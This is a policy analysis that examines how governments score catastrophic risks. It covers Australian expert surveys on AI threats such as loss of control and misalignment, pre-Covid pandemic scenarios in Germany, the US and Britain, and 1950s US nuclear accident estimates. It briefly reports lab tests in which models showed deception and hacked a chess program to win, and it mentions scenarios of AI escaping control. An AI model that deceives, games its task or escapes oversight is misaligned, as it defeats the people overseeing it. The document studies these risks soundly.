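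The median rating of "catastrophic" could support the higher figure if the experts meant that a typical case of loss of control would be that bad. But the question was about "potential severity", and some of them may have rated the worst case they could imagine, so the survey doesn't establish the comparison, though it could be right.

The matrix also understates the difference in impact, because its top row has no upper limit. If the British pandemic scenario killed the same share of Australia's population of about 27 million, roughly 340,000 people would die. Loss of control would reach the same row with 1,001 deaths. The British bands also make Australian disasters look smaller, because they were designed for a population two and a half times as large. Adjusted for Australia's population, the top band would start at about 400 deaths.

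The team also wrote that all five AI threats exceeded traditional dangers such as terrorist attacks on public transport. This seems inconsistent with its own survey, in which the median expert expected unreliable agents to kill at most 40 people, which is "limited" harm on the British scale. The 2026 British register puts terrorist attacks in public places in the same likelihood column but two rows higher for impact. The team used an earlier edition and a narrower kind of attack, but "all" still seems too strong.

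Good Ancestors had a stake in the result. Before the 2025 federal election, it had coordinated a campaign for an Australian AI Act and an AI safety institute, which included an open letter and a scorecard of candidates (*Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*). The stress test then found that an AI Act was the best way to make developers assess their models. This doesn't make the experts' answers wrong. The method's low threshold and five-year period favour the campaign by making AI look more dangerous, but the British bands make it look slightly less so.

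The press release was less precise than the survey. In it, the charity wrote that 42% of experts estimated that dangerous capabilities would kill over 1,000 Australians a year, or cost more than A$20 billion, unless the government regulated effectively. The experts had estimated the harm *if* the threat materialised, and only a third of them thought even moderate harm was likely. Newspapers do something similar with official scores. When Britain published its 2023 register, The National's *New government register lists most serious threats posed to the UK* (2023) gave the chance of a pandemic as 5–25%, but Walters (2023), in *UK warns '25 per cent' chance of 'catastrophic' pandemic*, gave the top of the range as the estimate.

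The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, had called for a pause on new rules for high-risk AI until officials had worked out which risks existing regulators could handle. The stress test was an attempt at that analysis, and the team's case for it doesn't depend on exact figures. The team argued that separate regulators already cover AI in medical devices and AI in aviation, but nobody is responsible for general-purpose AI. Without a national risk assessment, the team could compare AI only with foreign benchmarks. It offered its definitions and scenarios to security agencies so they could repeat the exercise.

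This is a reasonable defence, because officials can rerun the survey, which they couldn't do with a general warning that AI is dangerous. If they think the charity chose the wrong experts or set the threshold too low, they can use different experts or a higher threshold, and add classified evidence.

### A larger survey with a higher threshold

A much larger survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), avoids the mismatch between likelihood and severity. It asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland designed much of the method and wrote the first draft of the paper. The survey used the Delphi method, as RAND's researchers did, and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous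 estimates and reasons.

Each expert divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert could put 40 points on "substantial" and 5 on "catastrophic", for example. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones.

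"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths worldwide, more than US$100 billion in losses, or equivalent harm to something like democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030 if no new measures were taken.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 12% |
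| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (unsafe racing between developers) | 16.6% | 7% |

No risk fell below 5% even with the measures. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. But they described the measures only briefly, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another an international treaty.

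The experts also gave most responsibility for acting to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the public most vulnerable, and thought information, finance and national security were the most exposed industries. A government writing a register entry for AI could use these answers to choose an owner and decide which services to include.

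Saeri and colleagues were much more open than Good Ancestors about how they found their experts. They used a database of researchers and practitioners, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Participants also rated only the risks they said they knew about, so some risks received as few as 34 answers.

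The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the data or analysis. The study is not fully independent of the stress test. Its first author, Alexander Saeri, contributed to the stress test, and Greg Sadler, who runs Good Ancestors, is one of the study's many co-authors. If the two surveys agree, that may partly be because they consulted the same circle of people.

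### How far to trust the percentages

The financial threshold for a catastrophe is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. Losses of US$100 billion are about a thousandth of the world's yearly economic output, and nobody would normally equate them with a million deaths. The team first set the threshold at US$10 billion but raised it because some AI-related harms already cost more than that each year. When experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe, many of them may have been thinking of financial losses or damage to democracy, but a reader who sees only the percentage may picture a million deaths.

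The published figures are averages, so a worried minority can raise them. If a quarter of the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 70% and everyone else put it at 5%, the average would be about 21%, close to the figure for dangerous capabilities, even though three-quarters of the group thought a catastrophe unlikely. Saeri and colleagues report that disagreement about severity was greatest for these extreme outcomes.

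The percentages for different risks can't be added up either, because the categories overlap, as AI and pandemics do in the American assessment, and the same failure could cause several of the harms. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but these risks are not independent. The team did not estimate a total.

The two surveys' estimates are also hard to reconcile. In the stress test, the median expert gave loss of control a 10–20% chance of killing more than nine Australians or costing A$20 million. In the Delphi study, experts gave misalignment, the closest equivalent, about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe on the scale of a million deaths or US$100 billion. A disaster that large should be much less likely than one that barely passes the Australian threshold. The percentages are similar partly because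 misalignment is a broader category, the Delphi study covered the whole world, and one survey reported a median and the other an average. But experts may also be judging how worrying a risk is in general, and giving a similar percentage whatever threshold the question sets.

People with a record of accurate forecasting tend to give lower probabilities for extreme outcomes than specialists do. In forecasting tournaments cited by Saeri and colleagues, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but these were for a disaster that killed around 800 million people rather than one million. Saeri and colleagues consider their own results to be within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms. On the British matrix, a tenfold error could move a risk by one or two columns.

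In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) used expert estimates to make a starker comparison for the public, likening the current risk from AI to five Dreamliner airliners crashing every day. AI is not killing people at anything like that rate, so the figure presumably spreads the toll of a possible future disaster evenly over time. It is also based on what people believe, whereas airlines' safety records are based on counted crashes.

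One way to rely less on a single percentage is to divide the risk into separate scenarios. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, charts 12 scenarios by severity and duration. It separates "deviation", which falls short of the economic damage that US officials use to define a national-level event, from cases that cause great damage and are difficult to contain. If experts estimated the likelihood of each scenario separately, nobody could combine the chance of a minor escape with the consequences of a disaster.

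Another approach is to measure how well a country would cope. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes standard indicators of a society's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI, adapted from methods used for other dangers. One indicator might be the share of hospitals that could work for a week without networked computers. Officials could check that share today, although they could not learn from it how likely an attack was.

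The Australian public has in effect scored AI too. Researchers at the Australian National University surveyed more than 20,000 people in three rounds between November 2024 and February 2026, according to ANU National Security College's *No worries*. They used the answers to build a risk matrix of what Australians expected to happen and what they feared most. AI ranked among the leading security threats, according to ANU Reporter's *Australians rate AI, economic crisis and disinformation as leading security threats*. The survey is good evidence of public concern, which politicians have reason to care about. But it can't replace an official assessment, because most people have no special knowledge of how likely an AI disaster is.

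### What ministers and Parliament did

The stress test came out on 19 August 2025, while ministers were meeting business and union leaders to discuss the economy. Labor politicians disagreed about whether AI needed its own law, and the next day Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025) reported that the government was preparing to drop the idea of such a law. AAP's *Why Australian AI regulation could be a legal patchwork* reported that the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, promised a "gap analysis" to decide between existing laws and "one overarching bill". Good Ancestors had just published an analysis of that kind, but the Productivity Commission had asked for one before then.

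Parliament made its main request before the stress test, when a Senate committee's *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI, explicitly including general-purpose models. The government did not table its response until 1 April 2026, when it compared AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity (Australian Government, 2026). By then the proposal for mandatory rules had been dropped. Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, traced its end to May 2025, three months before the stress test, when Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic as the responsible minister.

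Campaigners got one of the two things they wanted. Late in 2025, Ayres announced an AI Safety Institute to assess AI's risks "dynamically over time", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025). In December the government published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws and gave the institute nearly A$30 million. But Australia had already committed to creating such an institute at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, so little of the decision can be attributed to the stress test. The institute's first publication was a study of how AI agents from different organisations might interact, a subject close to two of the five threats. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents*, the study offers a framework for analysing the risks.

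The government shifted its position again in July 2026, when it set up an Office of AI in the prime minister's department and proposed a new AI framework. The law firm Lander & Rogers expected the framework to reach Parliament early in 2027. Ministers also promised privacy reforms and a "digital duty of care" for companies. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, was sceptical, and her *Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail* (2026) notes that ministers did not say when the measures would start. These promises mostly concern consumers, and none includes a plan for a disaster that kills 1,000 people.

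When ministers did talk about AI escaping control, they pointed to laboratory tests. AAP's *Cheating deceiving govt pledges to probe AI risks* reported that Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, had warned that the most advanced models were "showing early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness". In one test, models that were losing to a chess program hacked it. British ministers also pointed to incidents rather than risk scores.

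Good Ancestors kept using the results. In *AI Transparency and Incident Reporting to Support Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), it cited the finding that 78–93% of experts thought current measures inadequate, and asked the government to set up an incident reporting system and make AI developers disclose risks. It left out the likelihood and severity scores, the part of the exercise most like a risk register. This makes sense for a campaigner, because the experts' opinion about current measures is easier to defend than their probabilities.

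### AI in Australian and Chinese emergency plans

Australia's crisis management framework names a minister and a coordinating department for each type of hazard it lists, but it does not list AI. Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors argue in Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* that officials would probably use the arrangements for cyber incidents, which cover damage to the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data. An AI model that taught someone to make a biological weapon would not cause any such damage, and the cyber security minister might be in charge of an emergency that mostly needed doctors and biologists. The National AI Plan commits the government to working out where AI belongs in the framework.

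China's formal plans go further. Grundy and Sadler report that its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security as a possible national disaster alongside earthquakes and cyber attacks, and that national guidelines define severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response. This gives AI an official place among acute dangers, which it lacks in the British register. However, Grundy and Sadler mention no scenario or estimate of likelihood. Officials can use severity levels to decide how strongly to respond once an incident has begun, but not to decide whether to spend more on preparing for AI incidents or for earthquakes.

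## Pandemic plans before Covid-19

Governments have been writing in detail about pandemics for much longer than about AI, and Covid-19 tested how useful those accounts were. In the years before 2020, officials in Germany, the United States and Britain had all described a severe pandemic and estimated how many people it would sicken and kill. When Covid-19 arrived, all three countries still ran short of protective equipment within weeks.

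A consequence document can fail because the people who could act on it never read it, because they read it but do too little, or because they prepare sensibly for the event it describes and then face a different one. These failures need different remedies. Wider publicity helps if a document has gone unread, but not if a parliamentary committee has already discussed it and put it aside. Neither publicity nor a bigger budget helps much if officials prepared for the wrong disease.

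| Document or exercise | Disease | People ill | Deaths | Deaths as a share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German risk analysis, 2013 | A modified SARS coronavirus | 78 million cases over three years, including reinfections | At least 7.5 million | About 9% |
| US pandemic plan, 2005 (severe case) | Influenza | 90 million | 1.9 million | 0.6% |
| Crimson Contagion, US, 2019 | Influenza | 110 million | 586,000 | 0.2% |
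| British register, 2017: pandemic | Influenza | Up to half the population | Up to 750,000 | 1.1% |
| British register, 2017: new infectious disease | Not specified | Several thousand | Up to 100 | Almost zero |

### Germany's coronavirus scenario

The German analysis came closest to describing what happened. In January 2013 the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, published the federal government's annual report on risks to the population, *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012* (Bundesregierung, 2013). It contained a scenario for river floods and one for a pandemic of "Modi-SARS", an invented coronavirus almost identical to the one that caused the SARS outbreak of 2003. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, led the work on the pandemic scenario.

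In the scenario, the virus passes from wild animals to people through markets in Southeast Asia. Ten infected travellers bring it to Germany, including a trade fair exhibitor and a student returning from a semester in China. Each patient infects three others on average, and each new round of infection takes about three days. No drug works against the disease, a vaccine takes three years, and one patient in ten dies.

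The authorities quickly quarantine contacts, isolate patients, close schools and cancel large events, which cuts the number of people each patient infects from 3 to 1.6. Even so, 6 million people are ill at once when the first wave peaks after about 300 days. The virus mutates, so people who have recovered can catch it again after about a year, and two smaller waves follow. At least 7.5 million people die.

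The analysts also ran their model without any countermeasures, and the first wave then peaked after about 170 days, with 19 million people ill at once. They pointed out that the authorities could use the time gained through countermeasures to produce and distribute protective equipment. German readers could therefore see the benefit of early action, which Britain's unmitigated scenario doesn't show.

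The analysts also predicted that hospitals would have to turn away people who needed treatment, and that many of them would die. Germany had no guidelines for choosing between patients in a pandemic, and the analysts advised against leaving the question until a crisis. They expected that manufacturers would not meet demand for protective equipment, medicines and disinfectant, and that authorities would contradict one another, making it harder to win people's trust.

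### What Germany did with it

In 2020 members of the Left party, then in opposition, asked the German government what had resulted from the report. The government replied in July that the Bundestag's interior committee had put the report on its agenda three times in 2013 and had dealt with it on 17 June. It said the findings on food had contributed to a law of April 2017 that lets the government control the production and distribution of food in a supply crisis. It also said that several ministries had worked on a new national pandemic plan in 2017.

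The government named no step on protective equipment or ventilators that it had taken because of the analysis. It said that the 16 federal states were responsible for disaster protection and health preparations, and that it had no information on whether they had done anything.

The food law may show that a scenario leads to action when the officials who understand a problem also have the power to fix it, because they don't need to persuade anyone else. The federal food agency wrote the part of the analysis on food, and its parent ministry could propose a law on the subject. The Robert Koch Institute wrote the part on hospital patients, but the states plan the hospitals.

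The analysts also described their work as a sober inventory that set no priorities, and wrote that politicians would have to evaluate the risk and decide what to do about it. When the Left asked whether anyone had carried out this evaluation, the government did not point to one. In April 2019, six years after the pandemic scenario, the Bundesregierung's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2017* (2019) summarised all six analyses since 2012 and added recommendations. The government told legislators in the report that the recommendations had no specific consequences for the federal budget, and that any measures would still depend on later political decisions and on the money available.

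The Bundestag's interior committee took up the 2019 summary on 13 January 2020, and the full chamber debated it on 13 March, when Covid-19 was already spreading in Germany. Manfred Sommer of the University of Hamburg examined both discussions in *COVID-19 und die Politik* (2020) and concluded that neither did justice to the danger. In the March debate, a member of the governing Christian Democrats stressed that Modi-SARS was a worst case and not a forecast.

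By then the scenario had found a large audience, seven years late. Bavaria's public broadcaster said the scenario had nothing to do with the new coronavirus. On social media, some people decided it was a plan for a deliberate pandemic. Sommer thought both readings were absurd, and asked why conspirators would have sent their plan to parliament as an official paper.

### The effect of a low likelihood

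Some commentators excused the politicians because the analysts had called the scenario only "conditionally likely", meaning it happens once in 100 to 1,000 years. Sommer objects that SARS had appeared just ten years earlier, and that outbreaks of Ebola, measles and influenza are not that rare either.

This criticism is only partly fair. The likelihood was for a pandemic that killed 7.5 million Germans, and none of those outbreaks came near that. Covid-19 didn't disprove the estimate either, since it was far less lethal than Modi-SARS. But smaller pandemics are more common than enormous ones, and a government that publishes only one extreme scenario, with a low probability, tells its readers nothing about less severe pandemics that are more likely. On the British scale, the German estimate is roughly 0.5–5% over five years, while the much milder British scenario has a likelihood of 5–25%.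 A legislator who took the German figure as the chance of any serious pandemic would have been badly misled, but the analysts had given no other figure.

Governments sometimes spend money on unlikely risks. Sommer points out that German officials put their extreme storm surge in the rarest class, at less than once in 10,000 years, yet the country has expensive, long-term plans for coastal defence. Smaller floods had been enough to justify those plans. People on the North Sea coast have seen water come over the dykes, but few Germans in 2013 had lived through a pandemic that closed schools.

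### Plans in drawers

Local health offices, which had to trace contacts and enforce quarantine, seem to have got little from the national scenario. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 10. Sitzung* (2025) records what several public health officials told a Bundestag commission on the pandemic in December 2025. Johannes Nießen, acting head of the federal public health institute, said that plans before 2020 had mainly assumed influenza and had often been left in drawers. Kristina Böhm, who runs Dresden's health office, said that a plan is no use if nobody knows where it is or if the people it names have left their posts. Peter Schäfer, chair of the association of public health doctors, said there had been no blueprints.

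A coronavirus scenario had been public for seven years, so Schäfer's remark suggests that local doctors either didn't know about it or couldn't use it. The analysts had deliberately kept their analysis at the national level and left local effects to local authorities. A health office with a dozen staff could have learned from the scenario that contact tracing would eventually become impossible, but not how many tracers to train.

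Industry apparently missed the analysis as well. The managing director of a hygiene products trade association told the television programme Frontal 21 that it had not reached makers of disinfectant. The government answered, correctly, that the report was public and any business could have consulted it, but a manufacturer has little reason to search parliamentary papers for an analysis of river floods and a hypothetical virus.

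German legislators and ministries received the document and did little with it, and many of the people who would have had to carry out a response probably never saw it. The event was well chosen, because the school closures and equipment shortages in the scenario were much the same as those in the Covid-19 pandemic. The government insisted in 2020 that Modi-SARS differed substantially from the real virus, which is right about the death rate.

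Germany nevertheless got through the first wave without the mass triage in the scenario, and 37% of its intensive care beds were free in mid-July 2020. The government credited this to slowing the spread and adding beds. But Germany also had far more intensive care beds than most European countries before the pandemic, so its success in those months is weak evidence for or against the analysis.

### Crimson Contagion

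Between January and August 2019, months before Covid-19 emerged, the US Department of Health and Human Services rehearsed a pandemic in a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion. In the scenario, tourists bring a new influenza virus home from China, and the first American case appears in Chicago. The outbreak leaves 7.7 million people needing hospital care and kills 586,000. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, 12 states, and dozens of hospitals and local health departments took part.

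The exercise exposed problems that recurred during the Covid-19 pandemic a few months later. Federal agencies were unsure which of them was in charge. States didn't know how to ask for supplies. American factories could not make enough protective equipment, and the health department lacked the money for a response on that scale. Officials described these problems in a draft report in October 2019 and restricted its circulation. On 19 March 2020, President Trump said nobody had known that there would be a pandemic of this proportion. The public learned about the report the same day, when the New York Times reported on a copy it had obtained.

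Hundreds of officials had spent part of the previous year working on almost exactly that possibility, so people in government had read the findings, though the president may not have. The exercise is still weak evidence about whether such documents lead to action, because China reported the first cases of the new pneumonia less than five months after the main exercise, and nobody could have built a mask industry in that time. Settling who was in charge would have been much quicker and cheaper, yet the administration was still changing this in March 2020, when it moved coordination of the response from the health department to FEMA.

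The exercise assumed influenza rather than a coronavirus, but this mattered less than it might have because hospitals need masks and a clear chain of command in either kind of pandemic. The exercise's projected death toll was also too low, as Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans.

### The money of 2005

Congress did pay for pandemic preparations once, when it had two official estimates of what a pandemic would do. The health department's pandemic influenza plan estimated that a virus as severe as the one of 1918 would make 90 million Americans ill, put almost 10 million in hospital and kill 1.9 million. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives Congress independent economic analysis, calculated that such a pandemic would shrink the economy by about 5% over the following year, roughly as much as a typical recession. It assumed, for example, that spending on restaurants, hotels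 and entertainment would fall by 80% for three months. In a milder case, about 100,000 people would die and the economy would shrink by about 1.5%.

It would be easy to conclude that the figures persuaded Congress to act, but the dates don't support this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | H5N1 bird flu kills six people in Hong Kong |
| 2004–2005 | The virus spreads through poultry in Asia and kills dozens of people |
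| Late September 2005 | The Senate votes to add $3.9 billion for pandemic influenza to a defence bill |
| 8 October | The New York Times reports on a draft of the health department's plan, including the 1.9 million deaths |
| 1 November | President Bush asks Congress for $7.1 billion |
| 2 November | The health department publishes the plan |
| 8 December | The CBO publishes its estimate |
| 30 December | Bush signs a law providing $3.8 billion |
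| June 2006 | Congress adds $2.3 billion |

The Senate voted for the money before either document was public, and the first sum enacted was almost the same as the Senate had approved. The CBO estimate therefore can't have started the process, though it may have reassured some members that the spending was reasonable. Bird flu was killing about half of the people known to have caught it, and Hurricane Katrina had just shown what happens when a government is unprepared.

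The health department's planners could have influenced President Bush before they published, since the administration had their drafts. Bush also seems to have been moved by an unofficial account of a pandemic's consequences. His homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, later recalled that he came back from his summer holiday in 2005 having read John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic, and told her that the country needed a plan. This is one person's memory of one reader, but it suggests that a detailed description of a disaster can affect somebody with the power to act, particularly when a similar danger is already in the news.

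In this case, officials did fairly well at both reading the warnings and acting on them, but the spending had mixed results because planners had influenza in mind. The government stockpiled tens of millions of courses of antiviral drugs, which were useless against a coronavirus. It also bought masks, handed out about 85 million of them during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and mostly failed to replace them. Congress's more lasting contribution was an agency it created in December 2006 to develop drugs and vaccines against any pandemic threat. Unlike the drug stockpile, the agency didn't depend on planners guessing the right disease, and it later helped pay for the Covid-19 vaccines.

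### Britain's two scenarios

British officials kept a pandemic at the top of their national risk register for more than a decade before Covid-19. The 2017 edition, the last before the outbreak, described an influenza pandemic in which up to half the population would fall ill and up to 750,000 people would die. A separate entry on new infectious diseases described an outbreak in which several thousand people would have symptoms and up to 100 would die.

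The register had no scenario between the two. Officials had probably based the smaller one on SARS and MERS, two coronaviruses that had each killed fewer than 1,000 people worldwide. Anyone comparing the entries would have concluded that a new disease was a problem for a few specialist hospital units, and that only influenza could overwhelm the country. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, over 2,000 times the death toll in the entry that described it best.

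The influenza scenario led to Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of the peak of an influenza pandemic, held in October 2016. About 950 people from central government, the health service, prisons and local emergency groups took part, including Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary. Public Health England, which ran the exercise, concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons. One was that care homes might not cope if hospitals discharged patients early to free up beds. In one month in the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes.

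The government set up a board to act on the lessons. Its most useful product was a draft law with emergency powers, which officials turned into the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. But from late 2018 the board did not meet for about a year, while civil servants prepared for a possible exit from the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, officials had completed work on only eight of the 22 lessons.

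Britain had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. In February 2016, health officials held a smaller exercise, Alice, about MERS. Participants discussed quarantine and contact tracing, and wanted to learn from South Korea, which had just brought a large MERS outbreak under control. Britain's main problem was that it had described the wrong event, but it also did little to follow up a rehearsal of something much closer to the right one. Officials read the reports on both exercises, but neither was made public until after the pandemic had begun.

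### The Inquiry's findings on risk assessment

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report, *Module 1*, in July 2024. The Inquiry found five major flaws in how the government had assessed risk. According to The Independent's *Government's 'fatal strategic flaws' in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*, Britain had prepared for the "wrong pandemic", and better preparation might have reduced both the deaths and the economic damage.

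According to a summary by NHS Providers (2024), the association of English health service trusts, the first item on the list was that officials relied too much on the single scenario of pandemic influenza. Hallett accepted that influenza deserved priority, but objected that officials had concentrated on it almost to the exclusion of everything else.

The Inquiry also criticised officials for planning to deal with the effects of a disease rather than to prevent its spread. They did this partly because they had chosen to plan for influenza. The 2011 national strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new influenza virus, which is reasonable for an infection that passes from person to person in two or three days. If deaths were inevitable, it made sense to prepare mortuary space and stockpile antivirals, while mass testing, border controls and large-scale contact tracing looked like a waste of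 money. Britain had to improvise all three in 2020.

An unmitigated scenario can encourage this way of thinking, because planners who see only its death toll may treat it as the outcome they have to manage. The German analysts avoided the problem by publishing both versions.

The Inquiry also found that officials had neglected how one emergency sets off others. The risk assessment covered the disease, but no scenario described what would happen to schools, businesses and other medical care if the government told everyone to stay at home. For most people, the response to the pandemic was the most disruptive event of 2020. The two remaining flaws were that officials failed to consider long-term risks and vulnerable people, and that the assessment was weakly connected to the plans that were supposed to follow from it.

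### The government's response

The UK government responded in January 2025 with a single cabinet committee for resilience, more outside challenge to its risk assessments and a national programme of exercises. It gave more details in July in its *UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025). The health department was to finish a plan for diseases that spread through the air and then adapt it to the other routes of transmission. The Cabinet Office also promised to review how to give more prominence to variations on a scenario.

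The UK Health Security Agency's (UKHSA) *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) is the fullest response to the problem of planning for a single scenario. The agency, which replaced Public Health England, calls it the 2025 edition but published it in June 2026. It covers 22 health risks over five years, with scenarios for all five routes by which infections spread: air, contact, food and water, blood or sex, and insects and ticks. Influenza and coronavirus pandemics now have separate entries. The agency wrote it for hospitals, councils, schools and businesses as well as for government.

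| The Inquiry's criticism | What the government changed | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on one scenario | 22 health risks, across five routes of transmission | A scenario for a wholly unknown disease in the health assessment |
| Planning for deaths and not prevention | A plan for responding to respiratory diseases, with others to follow | A published version of the pandemic scenario that shows the effect of countermeasures |
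| Neglect of knock-on effects | Software that links risks, and a review of plans for effects that spread between sectors | Combined scenarios in the health assessment, apart from one for a bad winter |
| Neglect of vulnerable people | An expert panel, and ratings of how some risks affect prisoners, care home residents and deprived areas | Ratings for risks with few or very local cases |
| Weak link between assessment and plans | An internal operational plan for each catastrophic risk | Public access to those plans |

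The Cabinet Office and UKHSA disagree about how to treat unknown diseases. The Cabinet Office gives "Disease X" a scenario and a score in the national register. UKHSA decided that its method was not appropriate for an entirely hypothetical threat, and expects that a new disease would probably resemble one of those it has described. That assumption is reasonable now that there are five routes of transmission to choose from, but officials made a similar one before 2020, when they expected any new disease to resemble SARS or MERS. The disagreement also matters for AI, because officials could cite UKHSA's reasoning to argue against scoring a loss of control, or the Cabinet Office's to argue for it.

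The two assessments also use different scales. A disease that kills 2,000 people scores "catastrophic" for deaths in the national register, but only "significant" in the health assessment, where the top band starts above 5,000 deaths. UKHSA averages its impact scores, while in the register the worst consequences count most. A hospital manager who reads both could easily think one set of officials was more worried than the other.

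Adding scenarios reduces the chance of describing the wrong event, but no list can include everything. The government is therefore testing a different approach with the Royal Academy of Engineering, in which officials start with the country's capabilities and assess how well they would work across many kinds of emergency. For example, the capacity to test a million people a day would be useful whatever the virus turned out to be.

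Exercises are the main remedy for plans that nobody acts on. The government scheduled Exercise Pegasus, a pandemic exercise involving all four nations of the UK, for September to November 2025, and plans a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030. If officials substantially raise a risk's impact score, that risk becomes a priority for one of these exercises. Previously, the score had no such direct consequence. The report on Exercise Cygnus took four years to become public, and the government has now promised to publish the lessons of each exercise, normally within a year, unless there is a good reason not to, such as national security.

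## Nuclear accident and nuclear war reports written for Congress

Officials who wrote pandemic scenarios could start from the 1918 influenza or SARS. In 1957 there had been no catastrophic accident at a nuclear power station to start from, and in 1979 there had been no war between two countries with thousands of nuclear weapons each. Congress asked for estimates of both. An AI scenario would also lack a past case, so these two reports are a closer precedent for it than the pandemic plans are. In both cases, a committee wanted the estimates because it expected to consider a particular bill or treaty.

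### The insurance problem

Congress first allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors in 1954. That year General Electric, which hoped to sell them, warned legislators that an accident could cost more than any single company or insurer had. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history written for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the three years of bargaining that followed.

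By 1956, insurers had formed pools that could offer each plant about $60 million of cover, four times the most they had offered any other American industry. The electricity companies thought this was too little. At a closed seminar that March, one said it would finish its reactor but not fuel it without more protection, and others said they would not start building.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled nuclear legislation for both houses of Congress, agreed that the government should pay for damage above the private insurance limit. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted unlimited government cover because nobody could calculate the largest possible loss. Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chair and a former insurance executive, wanted a ceiling that would not alarm colleagues worried about the budget. The committee's staff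 director suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars.

In May 1956, AEC commissioner Willard Libby weakened the case for unlimited cover by telling the committee that the worst accident at a fairly small reactor would cause at most $200 million of property damage. Anderson asked whether $500 million from the government and $60 million from insurers would then be enough. The AEC sent higher figures for larger reactors in June, but the committee kept its ceiling. The bill didn't reach a vote that year because Democrats had tied it to a much more divisive bill on government-built reactors.

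### The accident study of 1957

Anderson asked the AEC for a full study of accident damage in July 1956, after the committee had already approved its bill. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory did most of the work, and the commissioners received the result on 15 March 1957, ten days before new hearings began. The AEC report was titled *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, but most people called it WASH-740, its document code.

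The Brookhaven team imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about 30 miles from a major city. It had run for 180 days, long enough to build up a nearly full stock of radioactive material. The team considered three accidents. In the mildest, the material would escape from the reactor core but stay inside the containment building, and the public costs would come from evacuation and lost use of land. In the second, gases, iodine and a little strontium would reach the open air and kill between two and 900 people. In the worst, half of all the radioactive material would escape into the air. Depending mainly on the weather, this would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and cause between $500,000 and $7 billion of property damage.

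Readers usually remember only the top of each range. The team chose pessimistic values wherever it was very uncertain, but warned that some combinations of bad conditions could do even more damage and declined to set an upper limit.

Likelihood was harder to estimate than damage. Some experts refused to give a number, and the others put the chance of a major release outside the containment building at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor per year. The team admitted that such numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact". Using the most pessimistic figure and assuming 100 reactors and 3,000 deaths per accident, the team calculated that a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in 50 million, compared with one in 5,000 for a car crash.

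This comparison is correct but leaves out the insurers' worry, which was that all 3,000 deaths would happen in one place. The same assumptions imply one such accident every thousand years. On Britain's present risk matrix, it would have a catastrophic impact and a 0.5% likelihood over five years, which is in the second-lowest of the five bands. With the experts' most optimistic figure, the likelihood would be about one in two million. The matrix could show that the impact was severe, but not that the experts' estimates of likelihood differed by a factor of 10,000.

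### How much the study shaped the law

The Price-Anderson Act, named after Anderson and Representative Melvin Price, became law on 2 September 1957. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-256* (1957) gives its purpose as "to protect the public and to encourage the development of the atomic energy industry". The Act kept the $500 million ceiling on the government's share.

| Date | Estimate by | Heat output of the reactor | Property damage in the worst accident |
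|---|---|---|---|
| May 1956 | Libby | 100 megawatts | $50–200 million |
| June 1956 | AEC letter to the committee | About 800 megawatts | $180–900 million |
| March 1957 | WASH-740 | 500 megawatts | $500,000–7 billion |

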